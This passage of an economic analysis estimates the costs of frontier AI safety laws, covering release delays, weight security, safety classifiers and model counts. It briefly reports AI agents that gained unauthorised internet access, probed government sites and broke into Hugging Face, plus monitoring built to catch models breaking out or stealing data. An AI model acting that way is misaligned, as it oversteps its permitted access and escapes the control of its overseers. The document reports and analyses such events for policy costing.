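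The illustrative hours support this reply. If each additional regime adds 40 hours for the form and 50 hours of legal checks to a major incident, two more regimes add 180 hours to the original 1,500, or 12%. For a minor incident, each regime adds ten hours, so two more add 20 hours, or 20%. The developer still needs only one rota, so readiness costs hardly change.

These averages leave out timing. In the first three days, the people who understand the incident best are also trying to contain it, so time spent answering a regulator delays containment. The legal tests also differ, so lawyers may have to decide separately whether the same event must be reported under EU law and under US state law. A decision table prepared in advance would help, but it can't settle cases as unusual as the OpenAI intrusion.

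New York's office can reduce the duplication by designating a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own. A developer could then comply by following that rule and sending the state a copy of each report. CIRCIA probably wouldn't qualify, because the designated rule has to address catastrophic risk from AI models, and Congress has not yet passed a law that does.

The federal cyber rule contains a similar exception for companies that already report to another agency. CISA expected the exception to save money overall but couldn't estimate how much, because the savings depend on agreements it had not yet made with other agencies. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September 2026 that officials had paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident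 reporting* (2026).

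## Costs of delay, security and running safeguards

Safety obligations can cost a developer money by delaying its models, requiring stronger protection against theft, and adding computation to every answer a model gives. Estimates based on staff and testing omit these costs, any of which could exceed the cost of testing. For a developer with Anthropic's revenue, delaying one new model by 30 days could cost about $138 million on illustrative assumptions, nearly six times the $24 million cost of the hypothetical testing programme for a 2026 model. However, most of the delays and safeguards of 2026 had causes other than the EU, California and New York laws, so little of their cost is an incremental cost of those laws.

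### The price of a later release

A delay costs a developer the profit on sales that it never makes:

**Cost of delay = D × R × U × M × (1 − S)**

D is the number of days and R is the developer's revenue per day. U is the extra revenue the new model would bring in, as a share of R. M is the margin, the part of each dollar of lost sales the developer would have kept after paying to serve the customer. S is the share of those sales that customers merely postpone.

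Anthropic had revenue of $16,956 million from July to September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is $184.3 million a day. Suppose that a new model would add 10% to revenue, the margin is 50%, and customers postpone half of the affected purchases. A 30-day delay then costs:

**30 × $184.3 million × 10% × 50% × (1 − 50%) = $138 million**

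This is $4.6 million a day. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of delay |
|---|---|
| As above | $138 million |
| The delay lasts 10 days | $46 million |
| The margin is 15% | $41 million |
| The margin is 100% | $276 million |
| The model would add 31% to revenue | $430 million |
| Customers postpone 90% of the purchases | $28 million |

The 15% is Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter, as Nolan reports. It is probably too low for this purpose because it deducts research and other costs that continue during a delay. A developer that has already paid for its computers saves almost nothing when sales fall, so its margin on lost sales could be close to 100%.

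The 31% estimate is based on the assumption that one new model caused all of Anthropic's growth between the second and third quarters, when revenue rose by $57.3 million a day. Some of that growth must have come from older models and new customers, so 31% is a high estimate.

The share of postponed sales depends partly on how customers pay. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A subscriber keeps paying while waiting a month for a better model. A company that pays by use might postpone a project, run it on an older model, or take it to a competitor. Even postponed sales can be lost if the developer replaces the delayed model on the original schedule, because that model then has 30 fewer days on the market.

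### Pauses and withdrawals in 2026

The US government forced Anthropic to restrict its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. The order barred foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days later.

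Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the company lost only part of its revenue. At the second-quarter average of $127 million a day, and with the same assumptions as before, the withdrawal cost about $60 million:

**19 × $127 million × 10% × 50% × (1 − 50%) ≈ $60 million**

This leaves out staff time. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and its partners, and trained a new filter to block the technique that had prompted the order. It also sent senior technical staff to Washington (Fortune, 2026).

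The whole cost of the withdrawal came from a government order that relied on export controls. It therefore belongs in an estimate of the cost of government action on frontier AI as a whole, but not in an estimate for California's law. Anthropic could have reduced the loss with a system for checking nationality, which would have let it keep serving Americans.

OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October is harder to price because it stopped development rather than sales. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and the service for software developers kept running. It also reported that OpenAI would not restart the training run involved and would begin a new one with more measures to align the model.

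OpenAI therefore lost 11 days of work and some of the computing it had spent on the abandoned run. If $10 billion worth of chips had stood idle for that time, they would have lost about 1% of their value, or $100 million, at the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use. The real loss may have been smaller, because OpenAI could have put some of the chips to other uses. It was short of computing for customers that month and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

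The pause may also have delayed OpenAI's next model. An 11-day delay would cost $51 million at $4.6 million a day, but that rate is based on Anthropic's revenue, and OpenAI's could differ.

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks earlier in the summer. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving an amount. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, was still on hold in August.

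OpenAI made both pauses voluntarily, so on a strict count their compliance cost is close to zero. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. If a company pauses partly to avoid a stricter law, it is spending money because of a law that doesn't exist yet, and there is no standard method for attributing that cost.

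### Government access before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The delay this causes is shorter than 30 days if the developer would have spent some of that time on its own tests:

**Extra delay = government testing time − time the developer would have waited anyway**

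A government review adds no delay if it fits between the date a developer finishes a model and the planned release date. A developer that finishes a model 20 days before its planned release loses ten days to a 30-day review, at a cost of $46 million on the earlier assumptions. A developer that always leaves a month for its own final tests has no delay, as long as the government can test the same version at the same time. The cost rises if the government finds a problem late and the developer has to retrain the model.

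Developers also have to support the testing. Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and to provide significant computing power.

It is debatable whether these costs are voluntary. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that it works as one in practice. The government had shown with Fable 5 that it could take a model off the market. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A developer that agrees to early access after seeing this may be doing so to avoid something worse, so it seems fair to attribute at least part of the cost to government policy.

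### When competitors have to wait too

A delay costs a developer less if its competitors face the same delay, because customers can't switch to a better model. Most will keep using the models they have and buy the new ones later. If only one developer is delayed, some of its customers will switch to a competitor's better model and not come back.

In the formula, a shared delay raises S, the share of sales that are postponed rather than lost. If S is 50% for a company that waits alone and 90% when all its competitors wait too, the cost of a 30-day delay falls from $138 million to $28 million. These percentages are invented, and the difference would be smaller if customers could switch to a developer the law doesn't cover, such as a foreign company or one below the compute threshold.

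A shared delay also affects developers differently. The company with the best unreleased model loses part of its lead, while a company that is a few months behind gains time to catch up. Customers are worse off too, because they go without the better model no matter how many companies have to wait.

This may help explain why developers that pause want others to join them. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a pause coordinated with rival companies at a staff meeting in September 2026, but that agreement looked difficult. When OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer, Anthropic responded that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI therefore accepted that delay with no assurance that its main competitor would do the same.

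The laws in force impose little direct delay. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, mainly require disclosure, and neither makes a developer wait for approval. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill. According to Bores in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, it would have banned developers from releasing models that their own tests showed to carry an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

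Both state laws can still delay releases indirectly. If a large developer promises in its framework to finish certain tests before release, it is legally required to wait for them. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring a provider to hold back or restrict a model whose risk it judges unacceptable. But a model that passes on the first attempt has to wait only for the assessment.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the three federal proposals in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Delay could then be the largest compliance cost. If each review added 90 days and competitors faced the same wait, the formula gives a cost of $83 million per model, assuming 90% of sales are postponed rather than lost. If the regulator held up only one model and approved competing models immediately, the cost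 for the delayed model would be $415 million, assuming 50% of sales are postponed.

Long delays probably cost more per day than short ones, because a developer that releases several models a year could lose most of a model's time on the market. The SAFE AI Act, another of the proposals, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those limits would delay development itself, and this formula can't estimate the cost because nobody knows what the slower models would have earned.

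### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND defined five levels of protection, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, level 1 stops amateurs and level 3 stops criminal groups or malicious insiders. Level 5 is meant to protect a developer that a state has made a priority target.

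Nobody seems to have published a price for each security level. RAND wrote in 2024 that adequate security would require investment "well beyond" what companies seemed likely to make. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most developers at levels 2 to 3 and suggests that level 5 could take five years of research and massive investment. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach level 5, which implies that companies may not be able to afford it alone.

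After several security incidents in 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, according to 北京商报. At $290 an hour, the highest rate in the earlier estimates, 150 engineers would cost $87 million a year. Anthropic already employed them, so it gave up their product work rather than spending more on pay. That work could have been worth more or less than their salaries.

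Slower research could cost even more. Security controls restrict who can use a model, which software can run and which computers can reach the internet, so routine work takes longer. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that standards for AI data centres have to account for productivity. If a developer spends $20 billion a year on research computing and stricter controls waste 1% of it, the developer loses $200 million, more than twice the annual cost of the 150 engineers.

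In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argues that model weights are a good target for protection against states, and he rejects the view that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts that the task is very hard. Stuxnet, a computer worm, reportedly cost its creators around a billion dollars, and a developer that has to stop attackers with such budgets can't expect to do so cheaply.

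An estimate of the cost of complying with current law should include little of the cost of level 5. Campos reads the Code of Practice as requiring protection against everyone except states, and that corresponds roughly to level 3. If most developers are already at levels 2 to 3, the law requires them to move up by at most one level. California and New York don't prescribe a level.

Developers also have commercial reasons to protect their weights. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $1 billion in lost sales, and better security would reduce the chance of one from 5% to 1% a year. The security is worth up to $40 million a year to the developer, and customers or insurers might demand some of it anyway. But if the theft would also cause $10 billion of harm to other people, the same security is worth $440 million a year to society. A law requiring the developer to spend $100 million a year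 would add $60 million a year to what it would spend for its own benefit. This gap is probably small at the lower levels, where ordinary criminals threaten the company's own business, and large at level 5.

### Extra computing for each answer

Many developers use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Classifiers cost money on every request, so their total cost rises with sales, unlike the cost of testing before release.

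Anthropic's first-generation filter against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons added 23.7% to the computing needed for each answer and raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, according to the company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the figures for the filter's 2026 successor at about 1% and 0.05%.

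The table applies both sets of figures to a developer that spends $20 billion a year answering customers and has Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion. It assumes that every request goes through the filter and that the developer loses the revenue from each refused request.

| | 2025 filter | 2026 filter |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Yearly cost of extra computing | $4.7 billion | $200 million |
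| Refused requests | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Yearly revenue from refused requests | $258 million | $34 million |

Even the cheaper filter would cost about eight times as much as the $24 million testing programme. The saving came mainly from a first check that needs little extra compute because it reuses computations the model has already made. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this check passed only about 5.5% of traffic to a filter that uses more compute.

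The fall in refusals is less certain. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 0.38-point increase in refusals in the 2025 test was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a version of the older filter on real traffic, where it refused 0.073% of requests. Compared with that rate, the 2026 filter cut refusals by about a third, rather than the 87% that Anthropic reports. The 2026 filter's 0.05% rate counts all refusals, so it could include some requests that the filter was right to block.

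These results don't apply to every safeguard. The 1% is an estimate for traffic to one large model, Claude Opus 4, and a filter of the same size would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. Filters for other dangers also cost extra. Anthropic gave Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin against cyberattacks, knowing that it would block many harmless requests. The filter it added after the government's order flagged even more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic gives no percentage, but it reduces the effect on customers by sending blocked requests to an older model.

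OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new system for monitoring models during training and testing added roughly 20% to the computing it covered. The system looks for attempts to break out or steal data, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. At that rate, monitoring $5 billion of computing a year would cost $1 billion. OpenAI doesn't plan to charge customers for the system, according to The Next Web, so the money would come out of profits or other research.

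The law probably causes little of this spending at the two companies. Anthropic described its first filter in January 2025, before any of the three laws applied, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that some of the company's internal practices go beyond what current law requires. The incremental cost would be higher for a developer with no filters, because the Code requires enough safeguards to make the risk acceptable.

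### When competition would erode a voluntary cost

Bores argues that developers can't be relied on to keep paying for safety voluntarily. In his example, one company spends six months testing a model while another spends three and launches first. The first company loses customers, so it cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. He writes that developers are already shortening their evaluations.

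If he is right, a law that requires testing has an incremental cost even for a company that already tests its models. But the law can also make testing cheaper for that company. Suppose a careful developer delays each model by 90 days for tests and its competitors wait only 30. On the earlier assumptions, the careful developer loses $415 million per model if half of the affected sales are postponed rather than lost. If a law made everyone wait 90 days and the postponed share rose to 90%, the careful developer's loss would fall by $332 million, to $83 million, even though its testing had not changed. A competitor that had to wait 60 days longer would lose about $55 million.

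The calculation overstates the saving because it treats all 90 days in the first case as a delay that the developer bears alone, although competitors also wait for 30 of them. It still shows how a law's incremental cost can be negative for one company and positive for another. This may be one reason developers ask for common rules. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and OpenAI supports international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. Large companies may also favour such rules because they can afford compliance more easily than newcomers.

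The events of 2026 give mixed support to Bores's argument. OpenAI paused its training in the summer even though Anthropic did not, so competition doesn't always prevent a company from accepting a delay. But OpenAI acted after a serious and very public incident, so its pause is weak evidence about what companies do when nothing has gone wrong.

The competitive pressure to drop a safeguard also depends on its cost. A developer whose filter adds 23.7% to its computing bill could lose customers to a cheaper rival without one, but a 1% increase is unlikely to matter much. As safeguards become cheaper, developers have less reason to drop them, and a law requiring them adds less to what companies would spend anyway.

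The laws in California and New York offer only limited protection against competitive pressure to reduce testing. Large developers write their own frameworks and can amend them, so a developer could promise less testing and lower its compliance costs.

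## How the number of models and the size of firms change the totals

Analysts who agree on what it costs to test one model can still differ tenfold on the total cost of a law, because they multiply that cost by different numbers of models or firms. Their estimates can differ even more if they make different assumptions about how costs grow with the size of a model. A developer that invests €457 million in a model would pay about €1.0 million to comply under one such assumption and €79 million under another.

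### How many models cross the thresholds

In December 2023, The Future Society counted ten private-sector models trained with more than 10^24 operations. Six companies had built them, and two of the models were above 10^25, where the EU's systemic-risk duties begin. Early counts tend to be too low because details about training come out late. Using later data, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the totals for the end of 2023 at 19 models above 10^24 and four above 10^25.

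By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and 22 more that it couldn't rule out. It searched the releases of leading developers, benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. When a developer had published too little about a model's training, Epoch AI often estimated the compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 33 estimates are no more than 2.2 times the threshold, so some of those models may be below the threshold.

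The 33 models came from only 12 developers, the same number that Nagrath cites, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, the threshold in California and New York. Opus 4 may not have crossed it, because Epoch AI thinks the model could have used as little as half that amount. The Commerce Department had allowed for up to 15 companies above its thresholds. That looks high for 2025, although its proposed rule also covered planned training runs and large computing clusters.

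A lower threshold covers far more models. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, images or video. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Epoch AI had found at least 201 such models and possibly another 126. Their share of the total cost would be smaller than their share of the models. At The Future Society's figure of €30,000 per model for documentation, 201 models would cost about €6 million, while 33 models at €1.0 million each would cost €33 million. Many of the smaller models would cost even less, because the Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from most of the documentation.

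### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models from the total computing used for AI. They expect this total to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the growth of training compute from 2017 to 2023 (6.3-fold). They assume that 40% of the computing goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following past patterns. In 2023, for example, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The result depends heavily on the largest model's share. If one model uses half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it uses 5%, there could be 20. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives their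 median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

In a check against 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within the method's intervals. This is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be, because the method had been fitted to data from 2017 to 2023.

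Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts by projecting the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, the price of computing and the length of training. It then estimates how many other models will come close to that size. The median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 if investment stalls and 80 if it booms. By 2030 the median exceeds 200.

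The two forecasts for the end of 2026, 24 and about 30 models, are close. But both draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they could share errors. The database includes a model only if it meets a criterion such as being widely used, highly cited or expensive to train. This excludes few models near the frontier but many smaller ones. Of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, only 156 counted as notable.

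These forecasts are running totals of every model ever released above the threshold, so they are easy to misuse in cost estimates. The median for 10^25 rises from 117 to 165 in 2028, or about 48 new models. If each new model costs €1.0 million and each of the 40 models from 2027 needs two updates at €254,000 each, the total for 2028 is about €68 million. Multiplying €1.0 million by all 165 models would give €165 million, mostly for models whose main evaluation took place in earlier years.

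### How the forecasts compare with 2026

The forecast for 10^25 was on track when Epoch AI compiled its list. Epoch had found 33 models by mid-2025, already more than the lower end of the forecast interval for the end of that year. Adding all 22 uncertain models would bring the count to 55, still within the interval.

The largest training runs have grown more slowly, at least in public data. xAI's Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations in early 2025. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, also from xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. If the largest run had kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's median forecast assumes, it would have grown almost ninefold between those dates.

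One explanation is that developers have been using their computing power in other ways. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how they run many experiments to find better training methods before committing to an expensive run. Grok 4 used more training data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it much better than smaller competitors. If this continues, the state laws will cover fewer models than the forecasts imply.

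The other explanation is secrecy, since a developer that doesn't publish its training compute won't appear at the top of a public list. Epoch AI's list of 33 also stops before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so 33 is a minimum for 2026. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether the forecast of 24 models above 10^26 is right.

The European Commission probably has better data, because providers have to notify it within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that they will, according to its *Article 52* page. The Commission doesn't seem to have published a count.

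### What counts as one model

Developers often release several versions of a model, such as a faster one, a cheaper one and one trained to reason for longer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat these as one model if the same provider developed them from the same large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. This includes versions the provider makes by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one.

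The Commission's counting rule reduces the number of models more than it reduces the cost. If a provider makes four versions from one pre-training run, they count as one model, but the provider still has to manage the risks of all four. An analyst who uses the lower count has to allow for more testing per model. In California and New York, each version could need its own transparency report if it is new or substantially modified.

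Epoch AI also tries to count each training run once. Its forecast treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. However, the list of 33 includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as separate models. Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 are probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If all three share a pre-training run, the Commission's rule would reduce the list to 31.

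When another company modifies a model, the European Commission generally considers that company a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the model carries systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations. Based on Cottier and colleagues' estimate of the cost of GPT-4's final training run, a third of its compute would cost about $13 million, so ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the limit. The Commission thinks few modifications exceed the limit now, but expects more to do so as companies use more compute for them.

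Under the guidelines, a company that exceeds the limit when modifying a model with systemic risk has to meet all of the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duties as limited to documenting the modification, which is accurate for the paperwork but omits these further duties.

Several other rules make the number of covered models smaller than the number above the threshold:

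- The EU's rules don't apply to a model that a company offers only in another market, such as China.
- Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
- A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced and so doesn't carry systemic risk.

The last rule could matter a lot for older and smaller models, because the Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the Code of Practice cited OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model with systemic risk. Mistral Large, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations, is much closer to the threshold, so its provider would have a better chance of persuading the Commission. However, the provider has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply until the Commission agrees.

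### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because computing gets cheaper and training runs get larger. Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one so far. It covers a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no clear upward trend.

In 2028, a fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover about 48 new models and the moving threshold about 15. At €1.0 million each, the totals would be €48 million and €15 million. The true difference would be smaller, because the moving threshold keeps the largest models, which probably cost the most to test.

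A moving threshold also has drawbacks. A developer may not know whether the law covers its next model until it learns how large its competitors' models are. And if a certain amount of compute is enough to give a model a dangerous ability, that model doesn't become safer when someone else trains a larger one. The EU's partial compromise is to let the Commission change the threshold by a separate decision.

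### Two rules for how cost grows with scale

Renda and colleagues assumed that complying costs 17.2% of the value of any AI system, while The Future Society assumed that it costs roughly the same amount for every large model. The table applies both assumptions to the four models in The Future Society's memo. The last column adds 1% of the investment to The Future Society's figure, as an illustration.

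| Investment in the model | 17.2% of investment | Near-fixed cost | Near-fixed cost plus 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60.7 million | €10.5 million | €0.82 million | €1.4 million |
| €234.5 million | €40.4 million | €0.98 million | €3.3 million |
| €456.5 million (GPT-4) | €78.6 million | €1.03 million | €5.6 million |
| €1,992.5 million | €343.1 million | €1.41 million | €21.3 million |

For GPT-4, the proportional rule gives a compliance cost estimate 76 times as high as the near-fixed rule does. The two estimates cover different laws, but that explains little of the gap, because both consist mostly of staff time for testing and documentation.

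The proportional rule gives implausible results for large models because it treats GPT-4 as 2,685 separate €170,000 systems, as if the developer had to read the rules and hold the same meetings 2,685 times. Compliance would take about 1,000 full-time employees, counting both the hours and the extra staff in the study. It would cost €79 million, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire staff costs for 2022, which were about €83 million according to The Future Society's figures.

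The near-fixed rule does not work for small systems. It would put the cost of compliance at about €0.8 million for a system that cost €170,000 to build. The Future Society never meant the rule for such systems, but anyone using it has to decide how large a system must be before it applies.

The estimate can also be too low for the largest models because it leaves out monitoring, filters and security, which all cost more at a larger scale.

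A realistic rule therefore needs a fixed part and a part that grows with investment. With the near-fixed cost alone, compliance falls from 1.34% to 0.07% of the total as investment grows. If costs that grow with investment add another 1% of it, the share falls from 2.4% to 1.1% and cannot drop below 1%. The 1% figure is invented, but any cost proportional to investment sets a minimum share.

### Evidence on small firms

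The most detailed estimate for a small firm covers high-risk systems rather than frontier models. *The AI Act* (Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the consultancy Intellera, models a European AI company with 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million, and calculates its compliance cost in four ways.

| Method | Cost | Share of revenue | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 study's rate, applied to all revenue | €3.98 million | 17.3% | 70.6 |
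| The same rate, applied to research and development | €0.61 million | 2.7% | 10.8 |
| Software fees, compliance work and certification | €0.30 million | 1.3% | 2.75 |
| The same, with help from publicly funded hubs | €0.23 million | 1.0% | 2.02 |

(The totals match revenue of €23.0 million, slightly less than the paper gives.)

The estimates differ by a factor of 17 for the same firm under the same draft law. Most of the difference comes from multiplying the rate by research and development spending, estimated at 15% of revenue, instead of by all revenue. Revenue also pays for sales, hardware and customer service, none of which needs an AI safety check. That change alone cuts the cost by 85%.

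The paper's preferred method is the third, which adds up €146,400 in software fees, €138,000 for compliance work and €16,800 for certification. The compliance work is assumed to cost 4% of the research budget, the midpoint of an assumed range of 2% to 6%. Across that range, the total would be €232,000 to €370,000, or 1.0% to 1.6% of revenue.

This method also mistakenly understates staffing. Its software fees include the 2021 study's €71,400 for a quality management system, most of which was a full-time employee's salary. The total therefore includes the salary, but the count of 2.75 full-time staff omits the employee, so the firm would need nearly four. The estimate also excludes the cost of setting up its systems.

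None of these percentages applies to frontier duties. The modelled firm spends about €3.5 million a year on research and development, less than a tenth of the cost of GPT-4's final training run, so it would build its products on someone else's model.

### Which small firms cross the frontier thresholds

Few of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list are small. Google, Meta, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco are very large companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become large. The clearest examples of smaller firms are the French company Mistral and the American company Inflection. Inflection reported training Inflection-2 with 1.0 × 10^25 operations, right at the EU threshold. Its next model may have used only 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch AI assumed a higher figure because the model performed better than Inflection-2. It is therefore unclear whether Inflection ever exceeded the threshold.

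More small firms will probably cross the threshold of 10^25 operations as computing gets cheaper. At GPT-4's price per operation, a training run of that size would cost about $19 million. If that price halved every two years, the same run would cost less than $5 million four years later, which many start-ups could afford. They could then face Article 55 duties for a model that was no longer close to the frontier, unless the Commission raised the threshold or accepted their arguments that the model posed no systemic risk.

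The EU has no revenue threshold, so compliance can cost a small provider a large share of its revenue. The Future Society estimates a cost of €0.98 million for a model trained with 10^25 operations, which would be 9.8% of revenue for a start-up with €10 million in revenue. Halving the start-up's documentation and quality management costs would reduce this only to 8.0%, because evaluation accounts for most of the total.

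Revenue may be the wrong comparison for a start-up funded by investors, which can have low sales but a lot of capital. In The Future Society's figures, the developer of this model had invested €234.5 million in it, and compliance costs were 0.42% of the total.

Large companies can also spread some costs over more models. According to the guidelines, a provider can write one copyright policy for all its models, and may be able to reuse some of its safeguards. If a €330,000 quality management system covers all of a developer's models on Epoch AI's list, it costs OpenAI about €41,000 per model for eight models and Mistral €165,000 per model for two.

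California and New York protect small developers with their revenue test. At $150 an hour, the highest estimate for the first year of RAISE Act paperwork is $422,000. That would be 0.42% of revenue for a developer with $100 million in revenue, but a developer that size is exempt from most of the work. If its revenue grew past $500 million, it would have to pay for the paperwork and perhaps a $280,000 fee to New York. The total would be about 0.14% of its revenue, too little to be a good reason to stay small.

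The revenue test doesn't reduce the total cost much either, because most companies that can afford to train models above 10^26 operations have revenue above $500 million or belong to a group that does.

### Costs for firms that build on the models

Developers can pass compliance costs on to the companies that use their models. If Anthropic, with revenue of $68 billion, spent $24 million on a testing programme and recovered it all from customers, its prices would rise by about 0.04%. A start-up that pays $1 million a year for access would pay about $350 more. If Anthropic instead passed on monitoring costs of $1 billion a year, the start-up would pay about $14,700 more.

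A small developer may be unable to pass its compliance costs on to customers. The start-up with €10 million in revenue would have to raise its prices by 9.8% to recover €0.98 million, and its customers could switch to a larger competitor whose prices had barely changed. The start-up would then have to absorb most of the cost itself.

In return, customers get the documents about the model that Article 53 requires. If a developer spends €30,000 on these documents and they save each of 1,000 customers an hour of work worth €100, the customers save €100,000 in total.

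One rule in the guidelines could move the whole cost to a much smaller company. If a developer clearly excludes the distribution and use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the European Commission considers that company the model's provider. A start-up could then have to document a model it didn't train and may not be able to inspect, and also run safety evaluations if the model has systemic risk. It can avoid this by checking the developer's terms before building the product.

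### Totals for different counts

The table combines three counts with several unit costs. The numbers of new models are the yearly increases in Kumar and Manning's low, median and high forecasts for the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 2026. The low and high numbers of developers, 5 and 15, are the Code's chairs' assumptions, and the middle number, 12, comes from Epoch AI's list. The totals include the cost of work that developers would do anyway.

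| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models in 2026 | 19 | 32 | 55 |
| Developers | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| The Future Society's $1.11 million, per developer | $6 million | $13 million | $17 million |
| The Future Society's $1.11 million, per model | $21 million | $36 million | $61 million |
| $24 million testing programme, per developer | $120 million | $288 million | $360 million |
| $24 million testing programme, per model | $456 million | $768 million | $1.3 billion |
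| Testing team per developer, computing per model | $232 million | $448 million | $681 million |
| 17.2% of GPT-4's investment, per model | $1.6 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.7 billion |

At the same unit cost of $1.11 million, the total ranges from $6 million for five developers to $61 million for 55 models. By comparison, adding 30% to salaries for overheads raises The Future Society's estimate for GPT-4 by about 17%. An analyst with limited time should therefore decide what to count before refining the wage estimate.

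The size of the testing programme affects the total even more than the number of models does, since a $24 million programme costs about 22 times as much as a $1.11 million one. The most realistic calculation is probably the one that counts $15.7 million per developer for a team of 50 and $8.1 million per model for computing, because a developer with three models can use the same team for all of them but has to pay for computing each time. If developers would have done 90% of this work without the law, the incremental cost is about $45 million rather than the middle total of $448 million.

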